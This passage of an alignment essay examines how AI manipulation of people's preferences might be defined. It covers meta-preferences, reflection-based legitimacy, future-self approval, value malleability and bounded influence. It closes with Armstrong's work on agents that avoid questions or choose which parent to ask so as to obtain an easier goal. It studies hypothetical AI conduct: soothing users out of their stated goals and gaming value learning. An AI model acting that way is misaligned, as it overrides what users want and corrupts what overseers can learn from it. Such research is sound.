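A definition could leave that separation to the person by counting influence as manipulative when it changes their preferences in a way that violates their meta-preferences. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for fast food shows that she doesn't want to be talked out of her diet, so the soothing assistant violated a meta-preference she had stated. If she had asked for help worrying less, the same soothing might have been fine. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly said that consent can turn what would otherwise be manipulation into therapy or life coaching.

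Somebody replied that, even leaving cults aside, many people consent to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. Consent is a prediction that the changes will be good, based on what the person knows about the coach. It doesn't cover everything the coach might do.

Meta-preferences can also conflict. Harms gives an example in which he wants on Monday to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make that happen. An AI that attended only to the first wish would make the change, but Harms thinks it should respect his caution and leave him alone, even if the caution is unjustified. He wants the AI to follow his instructions rather than its own estimate of what he wants overall.

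The definition also fails when the AI changes the meta-preferences first. An assistant could persuade Alice in the autumn that worrying about her future cravings is neurotic, then soothe her in the winter with her full permission. Developers could rule this out by protecting her current meta-preferences, but then she could never legitimately change her mind about how she wants to be influenced. They could instead ask whether her new meta-preferences came about properly, but they would need another definition to answer that.

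Defining manipulation in terms of meta-preferences does require judgements about values, since a meta-preference is itself something a person wants. But it is only a small part of what they want, and an AI can often ask about it. For example, an assistant can find out whether Alice minds emotional appeals without knowing anything about her politics or her taste in music.

### Changes the person would trust as improvements

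Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, would replace "manipulation" with the broader notion of an illegitimate change. He builds on the reflection principle, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account of how people should regard their own future opinions. According to the principle, if I learned that I would be 80% sure of something tomorrow, I should be 80% sure of it today. In symbols, P(*H* | P′(*H*) = *x*) = *x*, where P is my present probability, P′ is my future one and *H* is the claim.

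Suppose Alice is 50% sure that the operation is better than the tablets and is about to see a second doctor, whom she trusts. She expects to come away either 80% or 20% sure, with equal chances. If a reliable friend told her only that she would come away 80% sure, she should move to 80% at once, because the doctor would presumably have had good reasons. Now suppose she is about to talk to an assistant that favours the operation and can bring almost anyone to 80% whatever the facts are. Learning that she will end up 80% sure then gives her no evidence about the operation, so she should not trust that change of mind and should stay at 50%.

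Philosophers soon found exceptions to the principle. People expect to forget what they had for lunch, and they may get drunk or be deceived into doubting their own memory. It would be foolish to adopt those future opinions now. Demski calls a process legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise, and he applies the idea to preferences as well as beliefs. For example, many people know they would enjoy heroin and want more, but they don't want to try it because they don't regard that new desire as a correction of their present one.

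This definition distinguishes between the two ways Alice might come to eat burgers again. Suppose someone tells her in September that she will be happily eating them in January. She can accept that future preference immediately if the reason is that her alarming test result belonged to another patient, but she has no such reason to accept it if an assistant will have soothed her. Unlike Harms's definition, this one also allows philosophy lessons for anyone who trusts philosophy to improve their views.

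The main weakness is that people can misplace their trust. A new member of a cult may sincerely expect the leader's teaching to bring them closer to the truth, so by their own standards every change it produces is legitimate. One could require the trust to be well founded, but someone would then have to say which processes deserve trust.

Demski does not claim to know what makes a change legitimate. He offers "legitimate" as convenient terminology and expects the answer to be complex in the same way that human value is. Byrnes agrees that the word is helpful, probably more so than "not manipulating", but he thinks it names a complicated mixture of desires people have about learning from an AI, so it isn't a True Name.

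Demski's idea is more promising as a guide to training. He imagines that people trust a slow process for forming their opinions but don't yet trust a fast, capable AI. They could train the AI to predict what opinions the slow process would eventually reach. The AI would learn from how their opinions shift, so nobody would have to supply correct answers. Such an AI would avoid manipulating people because manipulation would spoil the process it relies on, which is the same reason some people avoid hard drugs. It might also wrongly conclude that some of their feedback was illegitimate and ignore it, which Demski counts as a failure of the training.

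### Approval by the person's possible future selves

Demski's definition relies on the person's present judgement, while the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has sketched one that relies on many possible future judgements. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to make an AI report what it knows, for example that someone has tampered with a camera. An appendix discusses the subtler danger that an AI or one of its rivals changes what people value so that they are pleased with a bad result.

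*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it comes to value paperclips. People who have seen it are delighted with a world full of paperclips, so asking them whether things went well is useless. But in most other futures that look equally good today, people don't value paperclips. The paper uses this difference to detect the manipulation. It also separates the people who evaluate a future from the people who live in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please.

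A commenter on Byrnes's post, who said they had low confidence in their reading, restated the proposal as a rule. The AI should take an action only if the long-term future selves the person might become, under all the actions open to the AI, would on the whole approve of it. Each self can question an honest AI. The AI doesn't show the paperclip advertisement, because most of these selves have never seen it and hate the idea when they learn that showing it leads to a world full of paperclips.

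In the commenter's other example, an AI can give a person experiences that make them care more about cats or more about dogs. Earlier experiences have more effect than later ones, so the order matters, and the effects don't cancel out even if the AI shows the person everything. Let 0 be the person's present position, with positive numbers favouring cats. The first experience moves them by 1/2 in one direction or the other, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on.

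With three experiences there are eight possible future selves, evenly spaced from −7/8 to 7/8. An AI that prefers cats could choose the cat experience every time and produce the self at 7/8, who is glad it did. Under the rule, the other seven selves count too. Suppose each self objects to a result by the square of the distance between that result and its own position. The average objection is then about 1.09 if the person ends at 7/8, but 0.34 if they end at 1/8, so the AI does best by leaving the person close to where they started. As the number of experiences grows, the possible selves fill the range from −1 to 1, still centred on 0.

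This result depends on the symmetry between cats and dogs. Suppose one powerful experience moves the person by 1 towards cats, and none moves them towards dogs. The average self then depends on how much weight the designers give to the person eventually having the experience. If having it and never having it get equal weight, the average is 0.5, so the rule endorses half of the change. The designers might instead choose a weight of 0.1 because the experience is so elaborate that few of the AI's possible actions would create it, which puts the average at 0.1. Or they might choose 0.9 because the person would have the experience in ordinary life unless the AI took strange measures to prevent it.

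The designers also have to decide which selves to count. In the commenter's version, they can ignore future selves who have crazy beliefs or who went through clearly unacceptable processes. This requires some judgement about which changes are legitimate, though perhaps only in the obvious cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe a further problem that involves no manipulator. Suppose people can breathe air of many different compositions without immediate harm, but every composition except the normal one slowly drives them mad. Most possible futures then contain mad people, so comparing futures would suggest that madness is the proper outcome of human thought. They propose a presumption in favour of conditions like those people are adapted to. They do not simply favour whatever would happen by default, because the default may include other manipulators, which is also the problem with Harms's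 comparison.

They call the approach plausible but far from certain, partly because an AI would have to reason about what its adversaries could have done differently. The commenter recalled that Lukas Finnveden came to believe, after more thought, that the problem was harder than the appendix suggests. The commenter thinks the rule would probably give terrible results for extremely intelligent systems if people deferred only to future humans. But a person may choose a trustworthy AI as their "future self", and the commenter expects this to happen before the rule fails.

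### Byrnes's argument about free will

Byrnes thinks these attempts all fail because people's everyday idea of manipulation depends on mistaken intuitions about free will, and so may not correspond to anything in the world that a precise definition could match.

He starts from the idea that people often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they call a nappy disgusting. Similarly, when an animal or a person keeps surprising them, they come to see it as inherently unpredictable. If its unpredictable movements reliably lead to the same end, they say it wants that end. For example, someone watching a man drink coffee can predict that the coffee will reach his mouth without knowing exactly how his hand will move.

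People apply the same model to themselves. They picture a self whose wants cause its actions but have no causes of their own, so finding a cause for a want seems to make them less free. When Byrnes learns that an empty stomach releases a hunger hormone, he may feel that the hormone is partly controlling him.

On this view, whether someone was manipulated depends on where the chain of causes behind their action begins. If Ahmed presses a button because Bob lied about what it does, people trace the action back to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as Bob's instrument. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, they trace it only as far as Ahmed. But Ahmed's wants also have causes, including his upbringing, his biology and everything anyone has told him, and nothing in the physical world marks where the tracing should stop.

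People manage well enough with such intuitions. Byrnes points out that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, yet he could still work at NASA planning routes to it. A young AI might likewise get a long way with human ideas about free will. But the NASA engineer succeeds by using physics and ignoring the intuition. By analogy, an AI that learned to predict people very accurately would stop relying on the intuitive model of them, which includes the idea of manipulation. It might come to see a person as a programmer sees a user interface, as a system that responds to inputs, and letting such a system decide for itself would have no obvious meaning.

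Byrnes argues that people who learn how to change what others want mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. He notes that there is a book called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but none called "How to Manipulate People into Liking You". He fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own would do the same, even if it sincerely wished not to manipulate. It could gradually shift social norms towards its goal and regard every step as helpful advice.

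Byrnes's current guess is that manipulation has no True Name, or none that would help with alignment. The account of free will can't establish this by itself, because a concept with confused origins may still refer to something real, as Byrnes acknowledges when pressed. He wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that no definition exists, and he bases this on the failure of the candidates he reviewed. He is therefore generalising from perhaps a dozen attempts, and a good new proposal could overturn his conclusion.

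### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, a person and an AI have different preferences. The AI tells the person falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them false beliefs, and the person acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This description relies on beliefs, preferences and predictions, which Byrnes accepts as useful concepts.

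The description works for Bob's button and for the lie about closed restaurants, but it takes the person's preferences as given and measures the harm against them. The soothing assistant changes the preferences themselves and need not say anything false. So the reply shows that one important kind of manipulation can be defined precisely, but it doesn't settle whether the disputed kind can be.

Another commenter thought the everyday concept of manipulation was precise when understood in evolutionary terms. Persuading someone is counsel if it benefits their reproductive fitness, and manipulation if it harms their fitness and benefits the persuader's. Fitness can be defined without asking what anyone wants, but it's a strange standard for an AI that is supposed to serve people. By this definition, an assistant that persuaded a couple who want two children to have six would be giving them good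 counsel.

A more ambitious reply is that minds pursue complicated goals by dividing them into subgoals. A part working on one subgoal could often do better by overwriting another part's subgoal and taking its resources. If parts did this all the time, the mind could never finish anything complicated. Any general intelligence built this way must therefore keep its parts from manipulating one another. There may be one natural way to do this, which designers could discover and apply to an AI's dealings with people.

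Byrnes tested the argument with the example of a wet jumper that he wants to wear in ten minutes. The part of him trying to dry it might choose the hottest dryer setting and shrink it, but it doesn't delete his goal of looking nice. He said this was because the larger goal stays at the back of his mind while he works on the smaller one. The commenter answered that the real risk is that drying the jumper takes over all his attention, and that people do lose track of their larger goals this way. Another reader pointed out that someone who needs to buy food may tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but won't consider making themselves vomit to be hungrier at the shop. Nobody in the discussion could say exactly what rules out such plans.

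The commenter who proposed this argument called it frustratingly non-constructive, since it suggests that a definition exists without saying what it is. The argument may also be weaker than it appears, because the parts of one mind share a goal that determines which interference is harmful. An AI and a person may share no such goal, and the person may not yet know what they want. Byrnes makes a related point against the idea that an AI could learn what manipulation is by protecting itself. An AI that wants only paperclips resists having its goal changed because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. It has no experience of working out what it wants, the process people hope to protect when they object to manipulation.

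### Whether the problem is nearly as hard as alignment

One commenter accepted most of Byrnes's conclusion and was content for non-manipulation to be "nearly alignment-complete". On this view, a definition may well exist, but anyone who could specify it would have solved most of the alignment problem along the way. The phrase adapts an idea from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would also solve every other problem in the class.

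The proposed definitions give this some support. Those that depend least on a person's values either forbid useful teaching (Harms's comparison and the ban on aiming at people's wants) or can miss a slanted briefing (a limit on impact). The definitions that work better rely on reflection, trust or a choice of which future selves to count, and each of these requires a view about how people's values should develop.

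Part of the appeal of corrigibility was that developers could build a correctable AI without first understanding human values. A reader of Harms's work objected that if corrigibility depends on not manipulating people's values, developers would still need to understand those values. Harms replied that the AI would need at least a rough model of its overseer's values to avoid disturbing them, but that developers would not have to work those values out beforehand.

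A definition of manipulation could refer to a person's values without specifying them, leaving the AI to find out what they are. Legislators can similarly write a law against theft without knowing who owns what. But courts can apply that law only because they have rules for deciding who owns a thing, and a definition of manipulation would still need a rule for deciding which of a person's changing wants count as their own.

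## What people want when their wants can be changed

On many questions, people may not have settled wants before someone asks about them or tries to change them. That would make it harder to write a rule for deciding which wants are a person's own. The blood-pressure example is simpler because the patient has a usual pressure, and the doctor only has to measure it without raising it.

### When the order of questions settles the answer

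In 1950, interviewers asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and 36% said yes. They then asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, and 66% said yes. When interviewers asked the questions in the opposite order, support rose to 90% for the American journalists and 73% for the communist ones.

Armstrong uses this survey in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. He presumes that some respondents had firm views about press freedom or national security, but that most were mildly attached to both, and that the first question brought one of the two values to mind. He thinks it's a mistake to ask which answers showed these people's real values.

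Consistency doesn't identify the real answers either. In the original order, at least 30% of respondents wanted a freedom for American journalists that they would deny to communist ones. In the reverse order at least 17% did, so people were somewhat more even-handed. But someone who would ban both groups is also even-handed, and nothing in the survey favors one kind of consistency over the other.

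Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, separates several ideas that this example combines. Values are underdefined when people have no strong opinion and their answer depends heavily on how the question is phrased. They are changeable when they shift with social pressure, new roles or new information. They are manipulable when a capable person or AI can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction. They are contradictory when firm opinions conflict, as Alice's love of food might conflict with her wish to be healthy.

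A commenter thought that human values were less messy than this suggests, and that people are just bad at predicting consequences. The commenter thought that someone who could live for a while with choice A, and then with choice B, would have a firmer preference between them that was harder to manipulate. This is plausible for Alice's choice between the operation and the tablets, since much of her uncertainty is about what each would be like. It's less convincing for her diet, because a trial year of carefree fast food might make her prefer that life as well as inform her about it, and she would have to tell these two effects apart before she could trust the trial.

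### One choice with two opposite explanations

Developers may not be able to avoid these problems by watching what people do instead of asking them questions, because behaviour reveals what someone wants only if the observer assumes something about how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) illustrate this with a hand of poker in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

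A woman playing against Bob holds a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, only one beats her, a pair of tens that would give him four of a kind. However, he has been betting very confidently. She calls rather than folds.

When a poker player calls in a game against Bob, perhaps she wants the money and expects to win because of the cards. Or perhaps she wants Bob, expects to lose because he seems confident, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions, but calling is sensible under both.

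Watching her play more hands would not by itself show what she wants. If she could see Bob's cards and called only when hers were better, most people would conclude that she wanted the money, but they would be assuming that she acts to get what she wants. A woman who wanted to lose, and reliably did the opposite of what would achieve it, would play the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by splitting a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces this behaviour, even if that planner has to ignore the reward function. And if the pair (*p*, *R*) fits, so does (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person has the opposite wants and acts on them in reverse. Even an observer who knew what the woman would do in every possible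 situation could not rule out either pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out perverse ones like this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and reversing both signs adds very little to the program. Some absurd explanations, such as that people want exactly whatever they do, are simpler than the sensible one, because a sensible explanation has to record people's particular biases, including how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they would pay for chocolate or for wine. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and they give evidence but no proof for their conjecture that sensible explanations are complex.

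People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. An AI could use them too, so their result doesn't make value learning hopeless. But the assumptions vary between cultures and even within one person. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, some participants changed their minds about what was rational. An assistant that asks Alice which of her past choices were mistakes may therefore also influence her answer.

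The same ambiguity affects manipulation. Suppose Alice orders fast food every day after months of soothing. One explanation is that she still wants to be healthy and the assistant has overridden that want. Another is that she has new wants and is pursuing them sensibly. Both explanations predict the same orders. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. Applying this definition requires choosing a reward function first, so it can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

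An assistant that is unsure which explanation is right may also have a reason to change Alice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is 95% confident that health is what counts, in which case leaving her alone is worth 8 and changing her is worth 4. It gives a 5% chance to the other explanation, under which leaving her alone is still worth 8, but changing her is worth 100 because her new wants would be so easy to satisfy. Changing her then has an expected value of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.8, compared with 8 for leaving her alone, so the assistant changes her. In this case, the assistant manipulates Alice because it failed to determine what she wants.

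### Preferences that form while someone is asking

Asking a person about a preference can help to create it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews several decades of research on this. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain.

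Some preferences are more stable. The same review cites research finding that people in many cultures organise their values around a few lasting dimensions, such as security and benevolence. The evidence that people construct their preferences is strongest where they start without a firm view, which is also where Armstrong calls values underdefined.

Alice may have no settled preference between a small gain in survival and six months of rehabilitation. If so, an even-handed briefing helps her form a preference rather than uncovering one, and a different even-handed briefing might have led her to a different preference. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention, so an assistant that learns by asking cannot avoid influencing the person it is learning about.

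### Moral judgements that shift between sessions

People's answers also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight features of the patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, and how much they used to drink. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the features and the positions of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

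Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. When they saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients.

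The researchers take this link with difficulty as a sign that the changes were not just random, but it is weak evidence, because careless errors would also be most common in close decisions. The statistical models they fitted to each person's answers in each session give better evidence of real change. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which a constant rate of careless errors wouldn't produce. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.12.

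Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures. In one group, 147 people had relatively stable answers and stable models, while another 153 were relatively unstable on both. AI models trained on each person's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

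The researchers ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier judgement, their later one, some mixture, or neither when the person's judgements change. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an AI should probably follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. A training method that filters out noise suits the first explanation, while one that gives recent choices more weight suits the second. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

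The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a few days, and doctors' answers might change less. But even a small amount of such change matters here, because nobody manipulated these people. A perfect manipulation detector would flag neither set of answers, so it couldn't be used to choose between them. Determining what people want requires a test for legitimate change that accounts for fatigue, distraction and mood as well as manipulation.

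*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three difficulties, all of which are present in this study. The normative difficulty is deciding what the AI should aim at, the epistemic one is finding out what people actually want, and the dynamic one is that the target changes over time. More sessions and participants would help with the epistemic difficulty, but not with deciding whether a tired person's judgement should count.

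### Tests of legitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. She concludes that developers must keep AI systems from either causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones, which she calls the value change problem. An assistant that held Alice to her September instruction for the rest of her life, whatever she learned, would be preventing legitimate change.

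Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a friend's concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley keeps getting jazz videos from a recommender system and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same new value, so its merits can't explain why Elsa's case seems so much worse than Daniel's. Ammann suggests that the difference is how much the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this standard, Finley's case falls between the other two.

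If she is right, developers could identify manipulation before working out what people want. They could judge a change in values by how it came about, without first deciding whether the new value is good, and then count only the values that people reached legitimately.

But whether someone "could have stopped" depends partly on what they want by then. After six months, Elsa may be free to leave the cult and not want to. Daniel doesn't want to stop listening either. An observer who treats her contentment as damage and his as success has to decide that drugs and pressure impair judgement while patient listening improves it. Nearly everyone would agree in these two cases. Antidepressants are a harder case, because they can also change what someone cares about by acting directly on the brain, and many patients are glad of the change.

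A purely procedural test can also rule out changes that almost everyone would welcome. Ammann, who offers her account as a starting point, accepts that her test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. That is a reasonable value judgement, but someone who cared more about peace than about self-direction could reject it.

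Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a matter of how a person's preferences change over time. In their model, the person's preferences and beliefs change from step to step, as does the state of the world. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints. One limits conflict among the person's preferences, and another requires that the person, looking back, endorse what happened. Alice's case might satisfy both after a year of soothing, since she is content and approves of what the assistant did. A third constraint, bounded influence, is supposed to rule out cases like hers.

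Like Harms's measure, bounded influence compares a person's preferences with a baseline, but the baseline need not be the AI doing nothing. At each step *t*, let *D*(*t*) be the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and those under the baseline. The sum of these distances must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single distance may exceed a cap.

Suppose Alice's preferences amount to one number, the weight she gives to health over comfort. The budget is 0.5 over four months, and the cap is 0.3. With no assistant, a burger chain's advertising would lower the weight to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in successive months. With a human dietitian, the weight would stay at 0.8. The table compares a supportive assistant and a soothing one with each baseline.

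| Assistant | Weight on health, months 1 to 4 | Total distance from no assistant | Total distance from a dietitian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.0, not allowed | 0, allowed |
| Soothing | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, allowed | 1.0, not allowed |

Changing the baseline reverses both verdicts. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context, and in education might be a human tutor. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path includes addiction or the effects of discrimination. Designers can choose the dietitian over the advertising only if they already think the dietitian's influence on Alice is better.

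The formula also has weaknesses that a better baseline wouldn't fix. It compares averages, so an assistant with an even chance of pushing Alice's weight to 1.0 or to 0.6 would show no influence relative to the dietitian. It also adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change of 0.05 would use up a budget of 0.5 in ten months, even if Alice had simply learned something. Kanwal and Tran present the model as a sketch, and designers could fix both problems. But they would still have to estimate the person's well-being, which the AI is supposed to improve, so limiting influence doesn't solve the problem of determining values.

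### Whether idealised values are a fixed target

A natural reply is that Alice's changing wants were never the right target. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree.

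This offers some protection against manipulation. If developers define Alice's values as what the Alice of last September would have wanted after long reflection, nothing the assistant does to her in January can change them, provided that the reflection has a definite result. The assistant could still corrupt the evidence about those values.

Armstrong doubts that reflection leads people to a coherent end point. He thinks that the positions of professional philosophers, who reflect more than most people, often depend on contingent and random factors. He would rather study how they update their opinions than rely on an end point they may never reach. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which calls for AI that supports human flourishing, also does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point.

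Yudkowsky's definition allows for this, since it gives weight to wishes only where the extrapolation converges. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes combining all the states that human reflection might settle into and using what has the most coherent support among them. If a hundred versions of Alice reflected under slightly different conditions, 60 might put health first and 40 might put comfort first, while all 100 objected to being lied to. The target would then clearly include not lying to her. It would either leave out the choice between health and comfort or put health first, though under a different set of conditions only 40 versions might have chosen health.

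Someone therefore has to choose the conditions, including how much the imagined people learn. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders about the long-run behaviour of a mathematical game. Enough new knowledge might turn someone like the first into someone like the second, but it isn't obvious that the computer scientist's interests are what the hunter-gatherer wanted all along. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) points out that the proposal assumes an idealised state reflects people's values more truly than the messy preferences they express now.

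Yudkowsky leaves the choice of conditions to people themselves. He says the AI should follow their wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But people's wishes about this may be as unsettled as their other wishes. For example, when asked whether drunken behaviour reveals our true values, Armstrong answers, "do you want it to?", and points out that people will probably decide this while sober. A commenter recalled a legend that the ancient Sumerians considered major decisions both drunk and sober, and acted only on those they approved both times. That rule avoids favouring sobriety, but somebody still had to choose which two states to use.

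The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found attractive the view that people should value what an idealised version of themselves would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he explains why he came to doubt that this view can provide an authoritative standard, citing circularity and indeterminacy among its problems. He concludes that people can choose how much authority to give to different processes and hypothetical selves, which means they partly decide what their idealised values are.

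The conditions for reflection must also exclude some kinds of influence. Armstrong objected at the unconference that an AI could trick people while they reflect. If the imagined Alice grows up further together with other people, they will also persuade, shame and inspire one another, and the designers must specify which of these influences to allow. They could have her reflect alone, but solitude would influence her too.

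A defender can reply that the designers need only exclude crude influences, such as drugs, threats and lies. If every process that avoids these leads to the same conclusions, the finer distinctions don't matter. This is a good reply where reflection converges, as it may well do on many basic wishes. Where it doesn't, the subtler influences the designers didn't exclude will help decide the outcome.

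The resulting target does not necessarily forbid manipulation either. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, points out that the extrapolation already includes accuracy and competence, since the imagined people know more and think faster. It does not guarantee honesty in the same way. If idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, an AI following its wishes would deceive people. The paper would require honesty whatever the extrapolation concluded, which separates at least one part of the manipulation problem from working out what people value.

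### When the circle has more than one solution

Developers could try to solve the two problems together. They could start with a rough list of improper influences, estimate what Alice wants using only evidence those influences haven't affected, use the estimate to revise the list, and repeat.

This works well for the lie about closed restaurants. Whether Alice puts health or comfort first, she would want to know which restaurants are open. The lie goes against what she wants on every plausible account, so developers can disregard the burger order it led to without first deciding which account is right.

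For the soothing assistant, the procedure can reach two different answers, depending on what the developers assume at the start. If they assume that health matters more to Alice, then the soothing was manipulation, her later approval doesn't count, and the remaining evidence confirms their assumption. If they assume that comfort matters more, then the soothing helped her, and her later approval counts as evidence for that assumption. Both answers are internally consistent, and repeating the procedure won't move the developers from one to the other.

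The circle is therefore a problem only where plausible accounts of a person's values disagree about an influence. Developers then need an assumption from outside the circle. They might favour what Alice wanted before the assistant began to affect her, or give special weight to her explicit instruction. Armstrong thinks such choices are unavoidable, and that making human values fully precise requires value judgements. He later described his aim as having an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values", rather than aligning it with idealised values that people already have. On that view, deciding which influences on Alice are legitimate is part of constructing her values. Developers would have to decide before the assistant starts talking to her, because afterwards it could influence the evidence and the people making the choice.

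## Learning processes that the AI cannot steer

Developers who settle such questions in advance still have to keep the assistant from tampering with what it learns afterwards. Armstrong and several colleagues have studied whether developers can do this without knowing which values the assistant will learn. The strongest technical case for separation is that, if they can, at least one part of preventing manipulation is by definition separate from working out what people want, because developers can state it without specifying any values.

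### Why a learner may prefer an easier goal

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and considers the two goals equally likely to be right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which goal is right and treat the answer as final. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is the right goal, and each death is worth 1 if killing people is.

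One mistake is to have the agent judge every outcome by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. If it asks which to value, it will end up either baking one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or causing three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The remedy is to have the agent judge each outcome by the values it will hold when that outcome occurs. Asking then leads to 1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2, so the agent asks.

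The remedy fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying uncertain and killing three people is still worth 1.5. The agent's values change only when it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get someone to say "cake". Armstrong calls this motivated value selection, because the agent's current values partly determine which values it acquires.

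The reflection principle, which Demski uses to define legitimate change, rules this out for beliefs. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every goal *u* and every action *a*, the agent's expected future probability that *u* is right must equal its present probability:

E[P(*u* is right | *a*)] = P(*u* is right)

The rule allows the agent to learn. Asking can move the probability of cake from 1/2 to either 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both outcomes equally likely. But an agent that already knows the answer will be "cake" must already be certain of cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

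Armstrong found that even this rule is too weak. Suppose the agent knows it can make three of either cake or death and one of the other, but hasn't yet found out which is easier. Someone offers to tell it that the right goal is the harder one. This hint favours neither cake nor death, so it doesn't break the rule. But the agent expects to score 1.5 without the hint and 1 with it, so it will avoid the hint. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any further fact, such as that cakes are harder to make. He didn't know how to build such an agent, and he wondered whether the requirement was too strict to be useful.

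Armstrong also described an agent that he could specify in full, which is compensated when its goal changes. When it switches from goal *u* to goal *v*, its designers add to its score what it expected to achieve under *u* and subtract what it now expects to achieve under *v*. Its expected score is then the same whether or not it switches, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. However, before the switch, it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong called this a partial solution. He said the other, "much bigger", part of the challenge was getting the agent to converge on human-friendly values, which implies that the two parts have separate solutions.

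### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalizes these ideas. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while acting on it. In the main example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks only one parent and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

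Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask, and a child who maximises expected reward will ask the mother. Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right.

| Parent asked | Reward if banking is right | Reward if medicine is right | Career the child adopts | Reward the child expects |
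|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better whichever career is right. But the child asks the mother, because the choice of parent also determines which reward function applies, and the child gets a reward of 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking him. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

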